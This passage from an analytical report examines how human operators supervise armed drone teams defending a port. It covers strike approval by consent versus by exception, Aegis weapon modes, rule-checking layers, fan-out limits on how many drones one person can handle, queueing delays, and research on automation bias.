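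The area and the expiry time depend on each other, especially if the drones lose sight of the target. Work describes the TASM, an American anti-ship missile of the 1980s that flew to a ship's estimated position and then searched the area the ship could have reached since launch. The same geometry applies in the port. If track 52 disappears behind a warehouse at speed *v*, then after *t* seconds it could be anywhere in a circle of area π(*vt*)². At 15 metres per second, that is about 0.28 square kilometres after 20 seconds and 1.13 after 40. Doubling the time quadruples the area and roughly quadruples the number of other aircraft that a drone could mistake for the target. An approval to strike a particular quadcopter should therefore lapse soon after the drones lose track of it, even if the approval was set to expire later.

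Revoking an approval only works if the message reaches the drone in time. Each drone should therefore check for a revocation immediately before it strikes, instead of relying on the permission it received half a minute earlier. An approval given in advance should also have a start time, for instance when a strike must wait until a ferry has left.

### Approval by consent and approval by exception

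Approval by consent means the system acts only if the person says yes, while approval by exception means it acts after a set time unless the person says no. These are levels five and six, respectively, on the ten-level scale of automation that Sheridan and Verplank drew up in 1978. At level seven, the computer acts and then informs the person.

In principle, the methods give different results only when the operator doesn't answer. Suppose the operator reaches 80 percent of requests in time and catches 90 percent of the mistaken ones among those. Under consent, 8 percent of mistaken requests lead to a strike because the operator wrongly approves them. Under exception, 28 percent do, because the 20 percent the operator doesn't reach in time also go ahead. Exception does better with justified requests. If the operator approves every justified request they see, 20 percent of those strikes are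 still lost under consent, while all of them go ahead under exception.

That calculation assumes that people check equally well under both methods, which only experiments can test. Ruff, Narayanan and Draper (2002) had people supervise one, two or four simulated aircraft that attacked targets. The participants worked by manual control, by consent or by exception, with a decision aid that was either perfect or 95 percent reliable. Overall, participants working by consent destroyed the most targets per missile fired, their aircraft survived best, and they understood the situation best. Understanding was worst under exception. With the 95 percent reliable aid, however, participants reported more work under consent than under exception because they double-checked the aid's suggestions.

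A second experiment, which Ruff, Draper and three colleagues reported in 2004, did not repeat the main result. Participants supervised two or four aircraft while software proposed new routes and identified targets, and consent did not perform significantly better than exception. Participants seldom used the automation, so the experiment was a poor test of either method. Reported workload stayed about level under consent as time pressure increased, but rose under exception, possibly because participants also had to watch a countdown. The researchers had expected exception to reduce workload under time pressure.

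Cummings and Mitchell, in *Operator Scheduling Strategies in Supervisory Control of Multiple UAVs*, tested management by exception for weapons release, in which the computer fires unless the operator vetoes it. Twelve people, most of them students or military personnel, each supervised four simulated aircraft attacking air defences. For three of the twelve, the computer showed a veto box for up to 30 seconds before arming and firing the weapons. The other nine armed and fired by hand, with varying help in planning. Occasionally a chat message cancelled a target, and anyone who missed the message could attack the wrong target.

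The participants destroyed eight cancelled targets, seven of them in the sessions with more unexpected events. Those using the veto box made more of these errors than the two groups with moderate planning help, even though they seemed to understand current events best. Cummings and Mitchell see this as evidence of automation bias, the tendency to accept a computer's decision without looking for reasons to doubt it. The evidence is weak, because each group had only three people and the differences between groups were not statistically significant. The group with the least help also made more errors than the two in the middle, which automation bias can't explain. The effect of a busy session is better supported than the effect of the veto.

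Operators still have to keep up with events under management by exception. In a modelling study of this approach, *Predicting Controller Capacity in Supervisory Control of Multiple UAVs*, delays from lost awareness cut the number of aircraft an operator could handle by 36 percent. High automation does not always save time, either. In US Air Force research between 2008 and 2013, which Ruff and Calhoun (2013) summarise in *Human Supervision of Multiple Autonomous Vehicles*, people took longer to choose routes with a highly automated but imperfect aid because they stopped to verify its answers.

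In a 1998 survey by Olson and Sarter, airline pilots preferred consent in normal conditions, but exception when they were short of time or heavily loaded, or when the task was complex or unimportant. But a pilot who is too busy to approve an action may also be too busy to veto it. At the port, the choice should depend more on how important the action is than on how busy the operator is. Drones that propose to swap sectors can go ahead if the operator doesn't object within ten seconds, because the operator can swap them back. A strike should need consent unless waiting is clearly more dangerous than a mistake, as it may be when thirty explosive drones arrive together. Cummings and Mitchell similarly accept exception for reconnaissance but doubt that it suits the release of weapons.

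### How an Aegis warship moves between the two

Warships have used both methods since the 1980s. The Aegis combat system connects the radar, computers and missile launchers on American cruisers and destroyers, and can track more than 100 targets. Crews program it with "doctrine statements", if-then rules about a tracked object's position, height, course, speed, identity and reply to a friend-or-foe signal. They write these rules for the threats they expect in a region and should revise them when the ship moves to another region.

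Aegis has four operating modes. In manual mode, a person carries out each engagement. In semi-automatic mode, the computer works out how to hit the target and a person makes the final decision. Auto SM automates more steps, but a person must still act before a missile leaves the ship. Auto-Special is the only mode in which the system launches by itself, at any track that matches its doctrine statements, unless the crew intervenes. Semi-automatic and Auto SM are approval by consent. Auto-Special is close to approval by exception, although the time for a veto depends on how quickly the engagement unfolds.

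A captain can also apply different modes to different threats at once. One doctrine statement might allow automatic fire at fast missiles skimming the sea, while another requires a person to approve any shot at an aircraft. The port's commander could do the same, using exception mode for small fast aircraft over the outer anchorage and consent mode for everything else.

A physical lock, the fire inhibit switch, backs up the software. While its key is at red, no missile can launch, whatever the computer calculates; a crew member makes the launchers live by turning the key to green. Scharre's *Army of None* (2018), a book on autonomous weapons, explains that crews can also cut the power to the launchers. Crews can test new doctrine with the key at red to see what the system would have fired at. A drone team could be tested the same way, flying for a week with its strike function locked while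 the software records each request it would have made.

Crews rarely let Aegis operate with full autonomy. The Navy normally requires a deliberate human action before a launch, and some officers distrust automatic fire because they find it hard to foresee how several doctrine statements will interact. When Scharre asked a Navy captain with a thirty-year career about leaving the system in Auto-Special with the key at green and nobody aboard, the captain had evidently never considered it. Work notes that the crew's ability to take back control quickly is especially important when friendly aircraft are flying nearby.

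Other defensive weapons make a similar switch. *Hands on the Trigger* (2026), from the advocacy group Americans for Responsible Innovation (ARI), lists the Patriot missile system and the Phalanx gun among weapons that can fire under set conditions without a person triggering each shot. In manual mode, Phalanx identifies a threat and recommends firing, but the operator fires the gun.

A mixture of modes fits the threats better than a single mode, but it is harder for the operator. In one experiment Ruff and Calhoun describe, people assigned jobs to several aircraft and then changed their routes. They finished both tasks faster when the tasks had similar levels of automation than when one was highly automated and the other was not. Results from a harder version of the test suggested that the mixture led to mode errors. These were imaging missions without weapons, but the same error over a harbour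 could be serious. An operator who has been approving requests by consent may not answer one that runs by exception, believing that silence means no. Each request should therefore show what will happen if nobody answers.

### A separate program that checks the rules

Engineers can enforce limits like these with a rules engine like the one Grosvenor and colleagues designed, kept separate from the software that chooses targets. BAE Systems' *Why military autonomy should think like a brain, not a black box* (2026) describes a similar "deterministic layer", which always gives the same answer to the same inputs and checks every proposed action against the rules of engagement, human authorisation, safety policies and geographical limits. The company makes such systems, and its example of a drone team that finds a target and then stops for approval is an illustration without test results to support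 it.

For a strike, the check could be quite short. The layer lets the action through only if

target ∈ *T* and position ∈ *A* and *t*₀ ≤ *t* < *t*₁ and *n* < *N* and nobody has revoked the approval

Here *T* is the approved target or group, *A* is the area, and *t* is the present time, which must fall between the start *t*₀ and the expiry *t*₁. The number of drones already committed is *n*, and *N* is the most the operator allowed. Every condition must hold, so a near-certain identification can't make up for an approval that expired two seconds ago. If a value is missing, the system should refuse the action.

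Grosvenor and colleagues include the units of each quantity in the records they give their rules engine, which prevents it from reading 50 feet as 50 metres. Their design follows an older one, Simplex, in which a simple, verified controller takes over whenever a more complicated one nears a safety limit. In the port, a drone whose strike fails the check could instead follow the intruder at a safe distance. The layer should run on the drone itself, as the last step before the weapon, because conditions may change after the operator clicks "approve".

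Keeping the check separate from the recognition software helps because the check does not share that software's training. Developers can retrain the software every week without changing the limits. Commanders must also be able to read the limits, because they can hardly approve ones that only a programmer understands. Researchers at the Naval Postgraduate School who build ethical constraints into mission orders want each step to work for human commanders as well as for unmanned systems.

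The layer cannot check whether its inputs are true. If the recognition software mistakes a surveyor's quadcopter for the approved target and gives it the target's track number, the strike passes every test. Under the rules that Cullen and colleagues write for their relief drones, a drone normally accepts tasks only from the lead drone, but it also accepts them from a human member of the coalition in an emergency. If the drone cannot reliably establish who is calling, the program can apply that rule perfectly and still accept tasks from an impostor.

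Some limits are also hard to word exactly. One of the relief drones may cross a no-fly zone for a task of "sufficient importance", but somebody has to decide beforehand how important each task is. Under the law of war, attackers must weigh expected harm to civilians against the military advantage. A program can compare two numbers that people have supplied, but choosing the numbers is most of the judgment. It also cannot recognise that a rule has stopped making sense, for example when an intruder turns for home while the approval is still valid.

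A badly written rule will also fail in the same way on all twelve drones, since each runs the same copy. Grosvenor and colleagues cite nuclear plants, where engineers guard against shared software faults by building backup systems differently. A cheaper measure for the port is to test every rule on both strikes it should allow and strikes it should block, because a layer that blocks everything would pass a test that used only the second kind.

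### Approving one strike, a group or a whole zone

Individual approval gives the closest control, but the Pentagon's rules also let an operator select a specific group of targets. One weapon built for this, described by Work, is the CBU-105, a bomb that releases 40 small munitions over an area of about 1,500 by 500 feet. Each munition can use its own sensors to pick out an armoured vehicle. A person chooses the group of vehicles, but nobody approves the target each munition picks. American forces used the weapon in the 2003 invasion of Iraq.

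An operator must be surer of each target when approving strikes on a group than when approving a single strike. If each of thirty aircraft independently has a 1 percent chance of being harmless, the chance that at least one is harmless is 1 − 0.99³⁰, or about 26 percent. An operator who would approve any one of those strikes might hesitate to approve them all. In practice, the risks are rarely independent. Thirty aircraft flying in formation at the same speed are probably all hostile, while an aircraft hovering to one side with a camera is more doubtful.

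A group approval should therefore list track numbers instead of giving a description. The operator can look over the thirty symbols, remove the one that is hovering and approve the other twenty-nine. A news crew's drone that arrives a minute later is not on the list, but a description such as "quadcopters heading for the tankers" might cover it.

A cap on the number of strikes lets the operator check the results before approving more. *Army of None* points out that a machine and all others of its type will keep repeating the same mistake, whereas another person in the same position might judge differently. If the port's operator approves six strikes at a time, an error in the recognition software can cause at most six wrong strikes before somebody reviews the results. But the pause may let attackers through, so the commander might raise the cap as the attack gets closer to the tankers.

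Approving a zone goes further, because it covers anything that enters the area and fits the description before the time runs out. This is safest where almost nothing except valid targets can be present. The US Navy's CAPTOR mine, introduced in 1979, sat in deep water and released a torpedo when it detected an enemy submarine. It ignored surface ships, and friendly submarine crews knew where the mines were, so Work rates the risk of hitting a wrong target as extremely low. The Pentagon never fielded LOCAAS, a small flying weapon that could search 62 square miles for missile launchers. It passed its tests, but officials feared that it would attack the wrong things, especially if it searched a larger area or for longer.

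A harbour has far more innocent traffic than the deep ocean, but a commander can reduce it. The US Air Force describes base defence zones, in which friendly aircraft follow set procedures for entering, leaving and identifying themselves. Two American submarine bases have prohibited airspace overhead, which cuts the number of low flights and makes hostile ones easier to pick out. An intruder may still be harmless, since a lost hobbyist can also enter a prohibited area.

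The port's commander could reasonably keep individual approval for the docks and allow group approval by track number over open water. Zone approval might be acceptable over the outer anchorage on a night when the harbour is closed to traffic, if it is limited to ten minutes and six strikes. If somebody on an anchored yacht launches a camera drone in the ninth minute, the approval may still cover that drone, so the operator has to keep watching the zone and be ready to revoke the approval.

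## How many drones can one person supervise?

Approving actions, correcting drones and checking on drones that turn out to be fine all take the operator's attention. The port's commander gave one operator twelve drones. Whether that is too many depends on how long a drone can work before it needs the operator, and how long the operator then takes to deal with it.

### Fan-out

Olsen and Goodrich, in *Metrics for Evaluating Human-Robot Interactions*, proposed fan-out, an estimate of the largest number of robots one person can handle. It depends on how long a robot can work acceptably without attention (neglect time) and how long the operator needs to deal with it (interaction time).

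Suppose a port drone can search for 225 seconds before it needs help, and the operator then spends 15 seconds on it. The whole cycle lasts 240 seconds. While the drone works alone, the operator has time to serve 15 others, which makes 16 in all:

fan-out = (neglect time + interaction time) / interaction time = (225 + 15) / 15 = 16

With 16 drones, the operator finishes with the last one just as the first needs help again, which leaves no time for a call from the duty officer or a request to strike. Even this works only if no two drones ever need help at once. Sixteen is therefore the most one person could supervise, and a sensible team would be smaller. With 12 drones, the operator is busy for 180 of every 240 seconds, or 75 percent of the time.

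Engineers can raise this limit by making the drones more independent or the controls quicker to use. *Validating Human–Robot Interaction Schemes in Multitasking Environments* (Crandall, Goodrich and colleagues, 2005) treats autonomy and interface design together because both affect how much time the operator has for other robots. In the port, either doubling the neglect time to 450 seconds or halving the interaction time to 7.5 seconds would raise the fan-out to 31.

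The result also depends on what counts as working "acceptably", which somebody has to decide. For the same drones and operator, if the commander wants a person to check every drone after at most a minute alone, the neglect time is 60 seconds and the fan-out is 5. If the commander accepts ten minutes alone, the fan-out rises to 41.

Interaction time is hard to measure directly because it includes thinking. An operator who has let go of the controls may still be working out where a drone is. In *Fan-out*, Olsen and Wood therefore measured the fan-out people achieved and how long the robots stayed active, then used the equation to calculate interaction effort.

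### Waiting and lost awareness

The formula assumes that a drone gets help as soon as it needs it. In practice it may have to wait, and lecture slides from MIT list three reasons. The operator may not have noticed that the drone needs help, may be busy with another drone, or may still be deciding what to do.

Cummings and Mitchell (2008), in *Predicting Controller Capacity in Remote Supervision of Multiple Unmanned Vehicles*, added these waits to the fan-out model. In their simulation of identical, independent aircraft, the predicted number one person could handle fell by up to 67 percent, mostly because of lost awareness. Under management by exception, lost awareness alone caused the 36 percent reduction mentioned earlier.

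A simple version of the correction adds the average wait, *W*, to the interaction time:

fan-out = neglect time / (interaction time + *W*) + 1

If each port drone waits 10 seconds for the operator to notice it and understand its situation, the limit is 225/25 + 1 = 10 drones. The port's twelve drones are below the simple limit of 16 but above this one. The correction is conservative, because an operator can help one drone while another waits. But waits get longer as the team grows, so a commander can't measure *W* with four drones and assume it will be the same with twelve.

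### How busy the operator is, and how hard the work feels

Utilisation is the share of time an operator is busy. *Reverse to Advance* (2026) estimates it for a person who helps robots that are learning to handle objects, by multiplying the number of robots by the share of its running time that each one needs help. Ten robots would occupy the person for 8.5 percent of the time on a task involving a disk and 30.8 percent on one involving a test tube. At those rates, the person would be busy all the time with about 118 robots on the disk task or 32 on the test tube task.

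Several robots may still need help at once, because these estimates are averages from tests of one robot at a time. Every busy second also counts equally towards utilisation, although dragging a drone to a new sector is much easier than deciding whether a blurred shape is a police helicopter. Researchers therefore also ask people how hard the work feels.

In *FleetScape*, the building-inspection study with six pilots, Xu and colleagues did both. They first calculated a fan-out from interaction times measured in earlier trials. Launching a recharged drone took about 5 seconds, flying one by hand after a fault took 38, and planning a new route took 51. On average, each drone needed the pilot's attention every 263 seconds, and giving it took about 25 seconds, so the fan-out was 10.6.

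By that estimate, 5 drones would take up 47 percent of a pilot's time, 10 drones 94 percent, and 15 drones 141 percent, which is more than one pilot can give. The pilots rated their workload on a ten-point scale based on how much mental capacity they had to spare. The average rating rose from 4.2 with 5 drones to 5.8 with 10, and then only to 6.3 with 15.

The last step was probably small because pilots coped with 15 drones by giving up part of the job, not because the extra drones were easy to manage. One said that with a large fleet he concentrated on keeping the drones safe and had little capacity left to improve their routes. A workload rating can therefore level off because the person is no longer trying to do the whole job.

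Whether 15 drones were too many depends on the fleet's task. In seven minutes, each drone inspected about 40 points in the fleet of 5, 38 in the fleet of 10 and 32 in the fleet of 15. The drop at 15 could mean that the pilot was overstretched, but the site had only 532 points, so the drones may have begun to run out of points to inspect. The fleet of 15 still inspected the most in total, about 480 points, compared with 380 for 10 drones and 200 for 5. Someone who only wants buildings photographed might therefore choose 15. But the pilots knew much less about individual drones in the larger fleets, which matters more in a harbour where a drone may be following the wrong aircraft.

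Most of the professional pilots thought five drones was realistic outside a simulator. Xu and colleagues call 10.6 an upper bound and regard 5 to 10 as the practical range, because radio delay and poor video would lengthen every interaction.

### A hundred robots at Fort Campbell

The best-known evidence for much larger numbers comes from the final field exercise of DARPA's OFFSET programme, in November 2021. *Can A Single Human Supervise A Swarm of 100 Heterogeneous Robots?* (Adams, Hamell and Walker, 2023) reports a study of two people who took turns using a virtual-reality headset to direct aircraft and ground robots through a mock town. OFFSET called them swarm commanders, though in this report's terms they were mostly operators. Both had helped build the system and practised with it weekly.

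They wore a chest strap that recorded heart rate, breathing and posture, and a microphone that picked up their speech. Every five seconds, software turned the readings into an estimate of workload on a scale of 100, with 60 or more counting as overload. Over twelve shifts, 377 of 12,181 usable estimates were in overload. That is 3.1 percent. (The published figure is 3.2 percent, apparently because the researchers divided by the number of normal estimates instead of the total.)

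The overload came in bursts. On 16 November, the person in charge spent 35 minutes trying to keep as many vehicles moving as possible while visitors watched, and was overloaded for 16.2 percent of that time. The longest unbroken overload came the next day and lasted four and a quarter minutes, while the team was restarting its software after network failures and had only 30 simulated vehicles to direct.

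Overload depended on more than the size of the swarm, even for the same person. One of the two people was overloaded for 9.5 percent of an hour with 26 simulated vehicles, but for only 0.5 percent of a shift with more than 80 real ones. The comparison is rough because the team did not record speech during the simulated hour and had to use a typical value instead.

Both of them found it hard to choose vehicles one by one. Normally software picked the vehicles for each tactic, but on some shifts they had to pick every vehicle by hand because the software could not reliably keep real and simulated aircraft apart. Launching a real one by mistake might have endangered the safety crew. One described feeling "red lined" when picking by hand.

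The 3 percent figure is less exact than it looks. The headset had no eye tracker, so the researchers used an average visual workload from a model of someone supervising a single aircraft. That average would not have shown moments when the display became overwhelming. Stress raises the heart rate, which probably made physical workload look too high. The sensors also measured only strain and did not record how many problems the person missed.

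On 16 November, one person used 103 different vehicles over two hours, but not all at once. The aircraft's batteries lasted 10 to 20 minutes, so many vehicles were on the ground at any given time. At least a dozen of the 103 were simulated, because the team had only 91 real ones ready. The next day, more than 100 vehicles did have tasks at once, but all of them were simulated.

The supervisor also had help from people who swapped batteries, watched for danger and relayed radio messages, and from a colleague who was responsible for choosing which plans and tactics to launch. Adams and colleagues have good evidence that one trained person can send a large group of robots around a town and redirect them for up to three and a half hours. They did not test whether that person could also decide what each robot should be allowed to attack.

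On the last day, the two shared the swarm, each taking half of their area. One found this easier than commanding alone, but the other found it harder because of the extra talk and because it was hard to tell whose order had caused what happened near the boundary. A port commander who adds a second operator may therefore not halve the workload.

### When the team grows or shrinks

A drone team rarely stays the same size for a whole watch, because drones break down or land to recharge. In *Effects of Swarm Size Variability on Operator Workload*, Hunt, Landowska and colleagues (2026) tested how such changes affect the person watching. They showed 34 people seven-second clips of 4 to 24 simulated drones in four colours. In each clip one drone vanished, and the viewer had to name its colour and rate the mental workload.

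People tended to report a higher workload after the number of drones fell by two, and to some extent by four, than when it had been steady. After a small increase, they tended to report the same workload or a lower one. This pattern disappeared when the number changed by eight or more, but accuracy fell after large increases and rose after large decreases.

Hunt and colleagues explain the results by suggesting that effort carries over from a busier moment, while a large change makes people start afresh. The second part is doubtful, because they had predicted that larger changes would push workload further from its usual level, and the differences shrank instead. They still count the prediction as supported. If the pattern holds, a commander could add drones two at a time and land several together. But spotting a missing dot for seven seconds is very different from standing a watch at the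 port, where software would report a missing drone anyway.

The number of drones one person can supervise also depends on how long they work. *From One to Many* (2024) found that people rated a task as harder when more robots were active, particularly in longer sessions. More robots and more time also increased their emotional arousal. A team size that feels manageable in a ten-minute demonstration may therefore be too large for a night shift.

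### Dots or a heat map

A display can hide individual drones to make a large team easier to follow. In *Designing a User-Centered Interaction Interface for Human–Swarm Teaming*, Divband Soorati, Clark and colleagues (2021) showed 100 people two 35-second videos of 50 simulated drones. The first video showed the drones as separate dots, and the second showed them as a heat map, with colours marking where they were densest. Of the 100 people, 79 preferred the heat map for a large swarm, but 74 preferred the dots for finding errors.

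Divband Soorati and colleagues conclude that heat maps are more effective, but they measured opinions, not performance. Everyone also saw the dots first, which may explain some of the preference. The split is still plausible, because a heat map would quickly show the port's operator that no drone is covering the harbour mouth, but not that drone 7 is following a helicopter. The researchers suggest keeping the dots available for diagnosis.

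### Why the answers run from two to 174

*Plan or not* (2014), a study of people working remotely with a search-and-rescue robot, is at the low end, with a fan-out of 1.66 when the robot could not plan for itself and 2.30 when it could. One robot therefore took up about 60 percent of a person's time without planning and 43 percent with it. According to *Crowdsourcing Swarm Manipulation Experiments* (2014), Olsen and Wood had people send simulated robots to goals in a search and found that adding robots beyond about eight brought little benefit. That paper adds that some tasks show no such plateau.

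At the high end, the other OFFSET team, led by Northrop Grumman, had one user control 174 vehicles at the same exercise, according to *From Warfighting Needs to Robot Actuation*.

| Source | Robots per person | What the person handled | Basis for the number |
|---|---|---|---|
| *Plan or not* | 1.7 to 2.3 | A search-and-rescue robot | Share of time the robot took up |
| Olsen and Wood | About 8 | Single robots, each sent to a goal | Point where more robots added little |
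| Xu and colleagues | 10.6 calculated, 5 to 10 in practice | Single drones that needed help or a new route | Interaction times, awareness and workload |
| Adams and colleagues | About 100 | Groups carrying out a tactic | Workload estimated from body sensors |
| *From Warfighting Needs to Robot Actuation* | 174 | Groups carrying out a tactic | A field demonstration |

The numbers measure different things. One person may be able to keep 174 vehicles moving without knowing what most of them are doing, and the pilots in *FleetScape* would have lost track of what most of their vehicles were doing well before 174.

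Much of the gap comes from whether the person handles drones individually or in groups. If each drone needs its own orders, the work grows in proportion to the number of drones, and it can grow faster when they have to cooperate closely. *From Warfighting Needs to Robot Actuation* gives the example of an operator using two robots to push the corners of a box, who has to keep switching between them to hold it straight. At Fort Campbell, vehicles launched together often blocked one another, and the person in charge sometimes had to nudge them apart.

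An operator's work may hardly grow with the number of drones if orders go to the whole group. Divband Soorati and colleagues propose a map on which the operator marks an area of interest, and each drone passes the change on to its neighbours. Marking the area takes the same effort for 15 drones as for 500. By contrast, Steane, Oakes and colleagues (2023), in *Human-Swarm Partnerships*, describe an interface that let people manage four aircraft but was laborious because each one needed separate commands. They reviewed 55 papers and found little guidance on how to design for larger teams.

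The quality of the autonomy matters because the person has to deal with every fault the software can't handle. In *FleetScape*, each drone lost its GPS position about 0.4 times in seven minutes. If the software had handled those faults itself, the same calculation would give a fan-out of about 17 instead of 10.6. If jamming had made the faults four times as common, the fan-out would be about 5.

Judgment is harder to share out among a group. Suppose the port's operator needs 45 seconds to decide what an unknown aircraft is. Routine work on twelve drones takes up 75 percent of the time, which leaves 900 seconds an hour, enough for 20 unknown aircraft. If group orders cut the routine work to 15 percent, the operator could judge 68 an hour. The limit would then depend on how many aircraft need a decision, and hardly at all on the number of drones. Adding drones may even give the operator more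 to decide, because they find more aircraft. These figures are hourly averages and don't show what happens when ten aircraft arrive together.

### Testing the announced ratios

Oregon State University's *One Person Can Supervise a Swarm of 100+ Robots, Study Finds* asks whether one person can supervise that many robots and answers "Absolutely". The article then makes a considerable leap to delivery drones. On 17 November at Fort Campbell, in strong gusts, one type of aircraft began to fall soon after launch. The display had stopped updating, and the person in charge could not start ordering those aircraft home until it recovered. The mock town there had safety crews but no ordinary residents, whereas a delivery company would be flying over people who had not agreed to take part.

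The exercise also left out much of the judgment a military operator needs. Printed tags stood in for hostile people, civilians and bombs, and the software looked up each tag's meaning in a table. Reading a tag was enough to distinguish a civilian from a fighter, whereas real people can be very hard to tell apart. In earlier exercises, live video had been of little use outdoors because the picture was poor and the network could not carry much of it. A port operator who has to look at an intruder before approving a strike could not work without usable video. Adams and colleagues acknowledge that less reliable recognition, or even a few video feeds, could increase the workload.

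Northrop Grumman's figure of 174 vehicles has the same limits, and 90 of them were on the ground, where a robot in trouble can usually stop. The increase from one vehicle per soldier to more than 150 doesn't by itself support the suggestion in *From Warfighting Needs to Robot Actuation* that it could make a mission more effective "by several orders of magnitude". In *FleetScape*, three times as many drones did about 2.4 times as much work, on a task that was easy to divide.

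Such figures are also repeated without the conditions behind them. *A review of human swarm interaction* (Barca, 2026) cites the 174 vehicles as an example of what current methods allow, without describing the tags. Barca, who works for Australia's defence research agency, does warn that delay and jamming make it hard for an operator to know what a remote swarm is doing, and calls for more research on poor communications. The OFFSET teams had network trouble, though no enemy was causing it. One of the two people in charge later said "We were flying blind" about a delay that left the positions on the display at least half a minute old.

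Company announcements can be vaguer still. According to Aviation Week's *Aeronautics Demos Single-User Multi-UAV Operations*, the Israeli manufacturer Aeronautics Group said in June 2026 that it had demonstrated one operator controlling multiple aircraft. "Multiple" could mean two aircraft or twenty, and "control" could mean anything from approving each attack to pressing a launch button. A company can also raise its ratio of drones to operators without improving anything, by giving the operator fewer decisions. A drone that picks its own targets, as the Russian V2U appears to, needs no operator after launch, so its ratio has no upper limit.

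A more useful announcement would state how many drones were active at once, how many decisions the operator made per hour, how many of those decisions were wrong, and how many other people were involved.

The ratios reported from combat in Ukraine are much lower than those from exercises, with five bombers per operator in Lasar's Group and one drone per crew member in Swarmer's usual raids. These ratios may also reflect a shortage of drones, radios or targets worth a larger raid, so they do not show the limit of human attention. But the crews faced jamming and real defences, so their experience is a better guide for the port's commander than a count of vehicles at Fort Campbell.

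## What happens when decisions come faster than a person can judge them?

An operator who is busy 75 percent of the time has 15 free minutes in every hour. That free time doesn't help if a request to strike arrives while the operator is handling another and the attacker is a minute away. The port's commander therefore has to know how many seconds each decision can take and how long a request is likely to wait.

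### Thirty seconds to decide

Suppose the port's radar detects an unknown aircraft 3 kilometres out, flying towards a tanker at 50 metres per second. It will arrive in 60 seconds. The software needs 10 seconds to recognise it, and a port drone needs 20 to reach it:

time to decide = distance / speed − recognition time − flight time = 3,000/50 − 10 − 20 = 30 seconds

Those 30 seconds have to cover the wait for the operator's attention and the decision. If recognition and flight take the same time whatever the attacker's speed, an aircraft at 25 metres per second leaves the operator 90 seconds. At 100 metres per second the operator has no time left, so a person would have to decide before the aircraft appeared.

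### Requests in a queue

Requests do not arrive at even intervals. A simple model treats them as a single queue. They arrive at random, at an average rate of *λ* per second, and the operator answers them one at a time in order. Decision times follow an exponential distribution, which means that most are short and a few are very long. If an operator who never paused could answer *μ* requests per second, the average time from request to answer is

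*T* = 1 / (*μ* − *λ*)

and the share of answers that take longer than 30 seconds is e^(−30/*T*).

Twelve drones that each ask every 240 seconds send one request every 20 seconds. If a decision takes 15 seconds on average, the average time to answer a request is *T* = 1/(1/15 − 1/20) = 60 seconds, including 45 seconds before the operator starts on it. About 61 percent of answers take more than 30 seconds and come too late. With six drones, the average time falls to 24 seconds and about 29 percent of answers are late. Even an operator with nothing else to do would be late about 14 percent of the time, because some decisions take more than 30 seconds.

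The same formula shows why operators are tempted to hurry. If the operator of twelve drones spent 5 seconds on each decision instead of 15, only about 1 percent of answers would be late, but the model does not estimate how many answers would be wrong.

Some of the model's assumptions make the port look worse than it is. A drone that is waiting for an answer might not send another request. If each drone's next 240 seconds begin only after it gets its answer, the average falls to about 34 seconds and the share of late answers to 43 percent. Real decisions probably also vary less than the model assumes. If each took exactly 15 seconds, an operator who was free when a request arrived would never answer it late. Routine requests also don't have a 30-second limit.

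Other assumptions are too optimistic. The model assumes that attackers arrive at random, but an enemy sends them together. If thirty requests arrived at once and each took 15 seconds, the operator would answer the second just as time ran out and the last after seven and a half minutes. The model also assumes that the operator stays equally quick and alert all night. The percentages therefore don't predict what would happen at a real port, but in all these versions waits rise steeply as the operator approaches full load.

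### No defence, or no review

A late answer leaves the tanker undefended under approval by consent, and leads to an unreviewed strike under approval by exception.

Suppose 100 aircraft approach over several weeks, 95 of them attackers and 5 harmless, and the operator answers too late 61 percent of the time. Under consent, about 58 attackers get through before anyone approves a strike. Under exception, the drones try to stop all 95 attackers, but they also strike about 3 of the 5 harmless aircraft before the operator decides. Switching between the settings changes who is harmed by late answers, but does not give the operator more time to decide.

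### Boredom, then panic

Operators can also fail when no decisions are waiting. In 2004 Major General Michael Vane, who commanded the US Army's air defence centre, asked in an email how crews could be alert at the right moment in a job that was "23 hours and 59 minutes of boredom followed by one minute of panic". The email reached John Hawley, an Army psychologist who had worked on the Patriot air defence system since the 1970s. In *Patriot Wars* (2017), Hawley answers that people are very poor at watching a machine for long periods when nothing unusual happens, and that expecting otherwise is unrealistic.

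Norman Mackworth, a British psychologist, ran the classic test of this problem in the 1940s. People watched a pointer move round a blank dial in small steps for two hours and were asked to press a key whenever it made a double jump. They missed about 16 percent of the double jumps in the first half-hour and more than a quarter after that. The port's screen shows more activity than Mackworth's dial, but on a quiet night an attack would be much rarer than his double jumps.

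An operator who does notice something then has to work out what is going on. Hawley writes that people who have been monitoring a machine are slower to detect a problem and to step back in. In a 2017 driving simulator study by Eriksson and Stanton, 26 drivers took between 1.9 and 25.7 seconds to take back control of an automated car when there was no emergency. They would probably have been faster in an emergency, but taking hold of a wheel is also easier than understanding a crowded harbour. A port operator who needed 25 seconds to catch up would have 5 seconds left to decide.

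### How often people follow a machine that is wrong

Automation bias takes two forms. People may fail to act because the software raised no alarm, or they may act on wrong advice from it. Skitka, Mosier and Burdick measured the first form in a simulated flying task in 1999. People without an automated aid responded correctly to 97 percent of events, while people with one responded to 59 percent of the events the aid failed to flag.

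The second form matters more when a drone needs permission to strike. In *Bending the Automation Bias Curve*, Horowitz and Kahn (2023) gave a similar decision to 9,000 adults in nine countries. Each person had 7 or 10 seconds to judge from the wings and tail whether a pictured aircraft belonged to their own country or to an enemy. In most rounds, an AI program or a human analyst then suggested an answer, right or wrong at random, and the person could change theirs.

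People with the least familiarity with AI changed their answers after AI advice about 19 percent of the time. The rate was 29 percent among people with moderate familiarity and 22 percent among the most familiar. Harder rounds raised it by about 3.5 percentage points. Horowitz and Kahn conclude that a little knowledge of AI makes people overconfident in it. Their measure is only indirect evidence of bias, though, because changing an answer after good advice is the right thing to do.

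Kahn, Horowitz and Samotin (2026), in *What is Human in Judgment?*, measured mistakes by giving the same task to 236 cadets at West Point, the US Army's academy, and comparing them with 702 people of similar age from the earlier survey who had attended university. In the easier rounds with AI advice, civilians switched to a wrong answer 9.0 percent of the time and cadets 3.9 percent. Those figures include rounds in which the AI was right. When it was wrong, the estimated rates were 18.2 percent for civilians and 8.3 percent for cadets.

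The cadets also changed their answers almost twice as often when the adviser was described as extensively tested as when it was described as still in training, while the civilians made almost no distinction. This is encouraging, but it is not clear that the cadets' training explains it. They were much better at the task to begin with, scoring 77 percent in practice against 52 percent for the civilians, who were barely better than guessing. The gap in mistakes did remain after adjusting for practice scores. But the survey took only about 12 minutes, so it could not test how a trained officer performs in the sixth hour of a watch.

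Kahn and colleagues also report that both groups rejected correct AI advice in about 45 percent of trials, and conclude that people doubted good advice more often than they followed bad advice. The figure is probably misleading because, judging by the number of trials, it seems to include trials in which a person's first answer already matched the advice and there was nothing to change.

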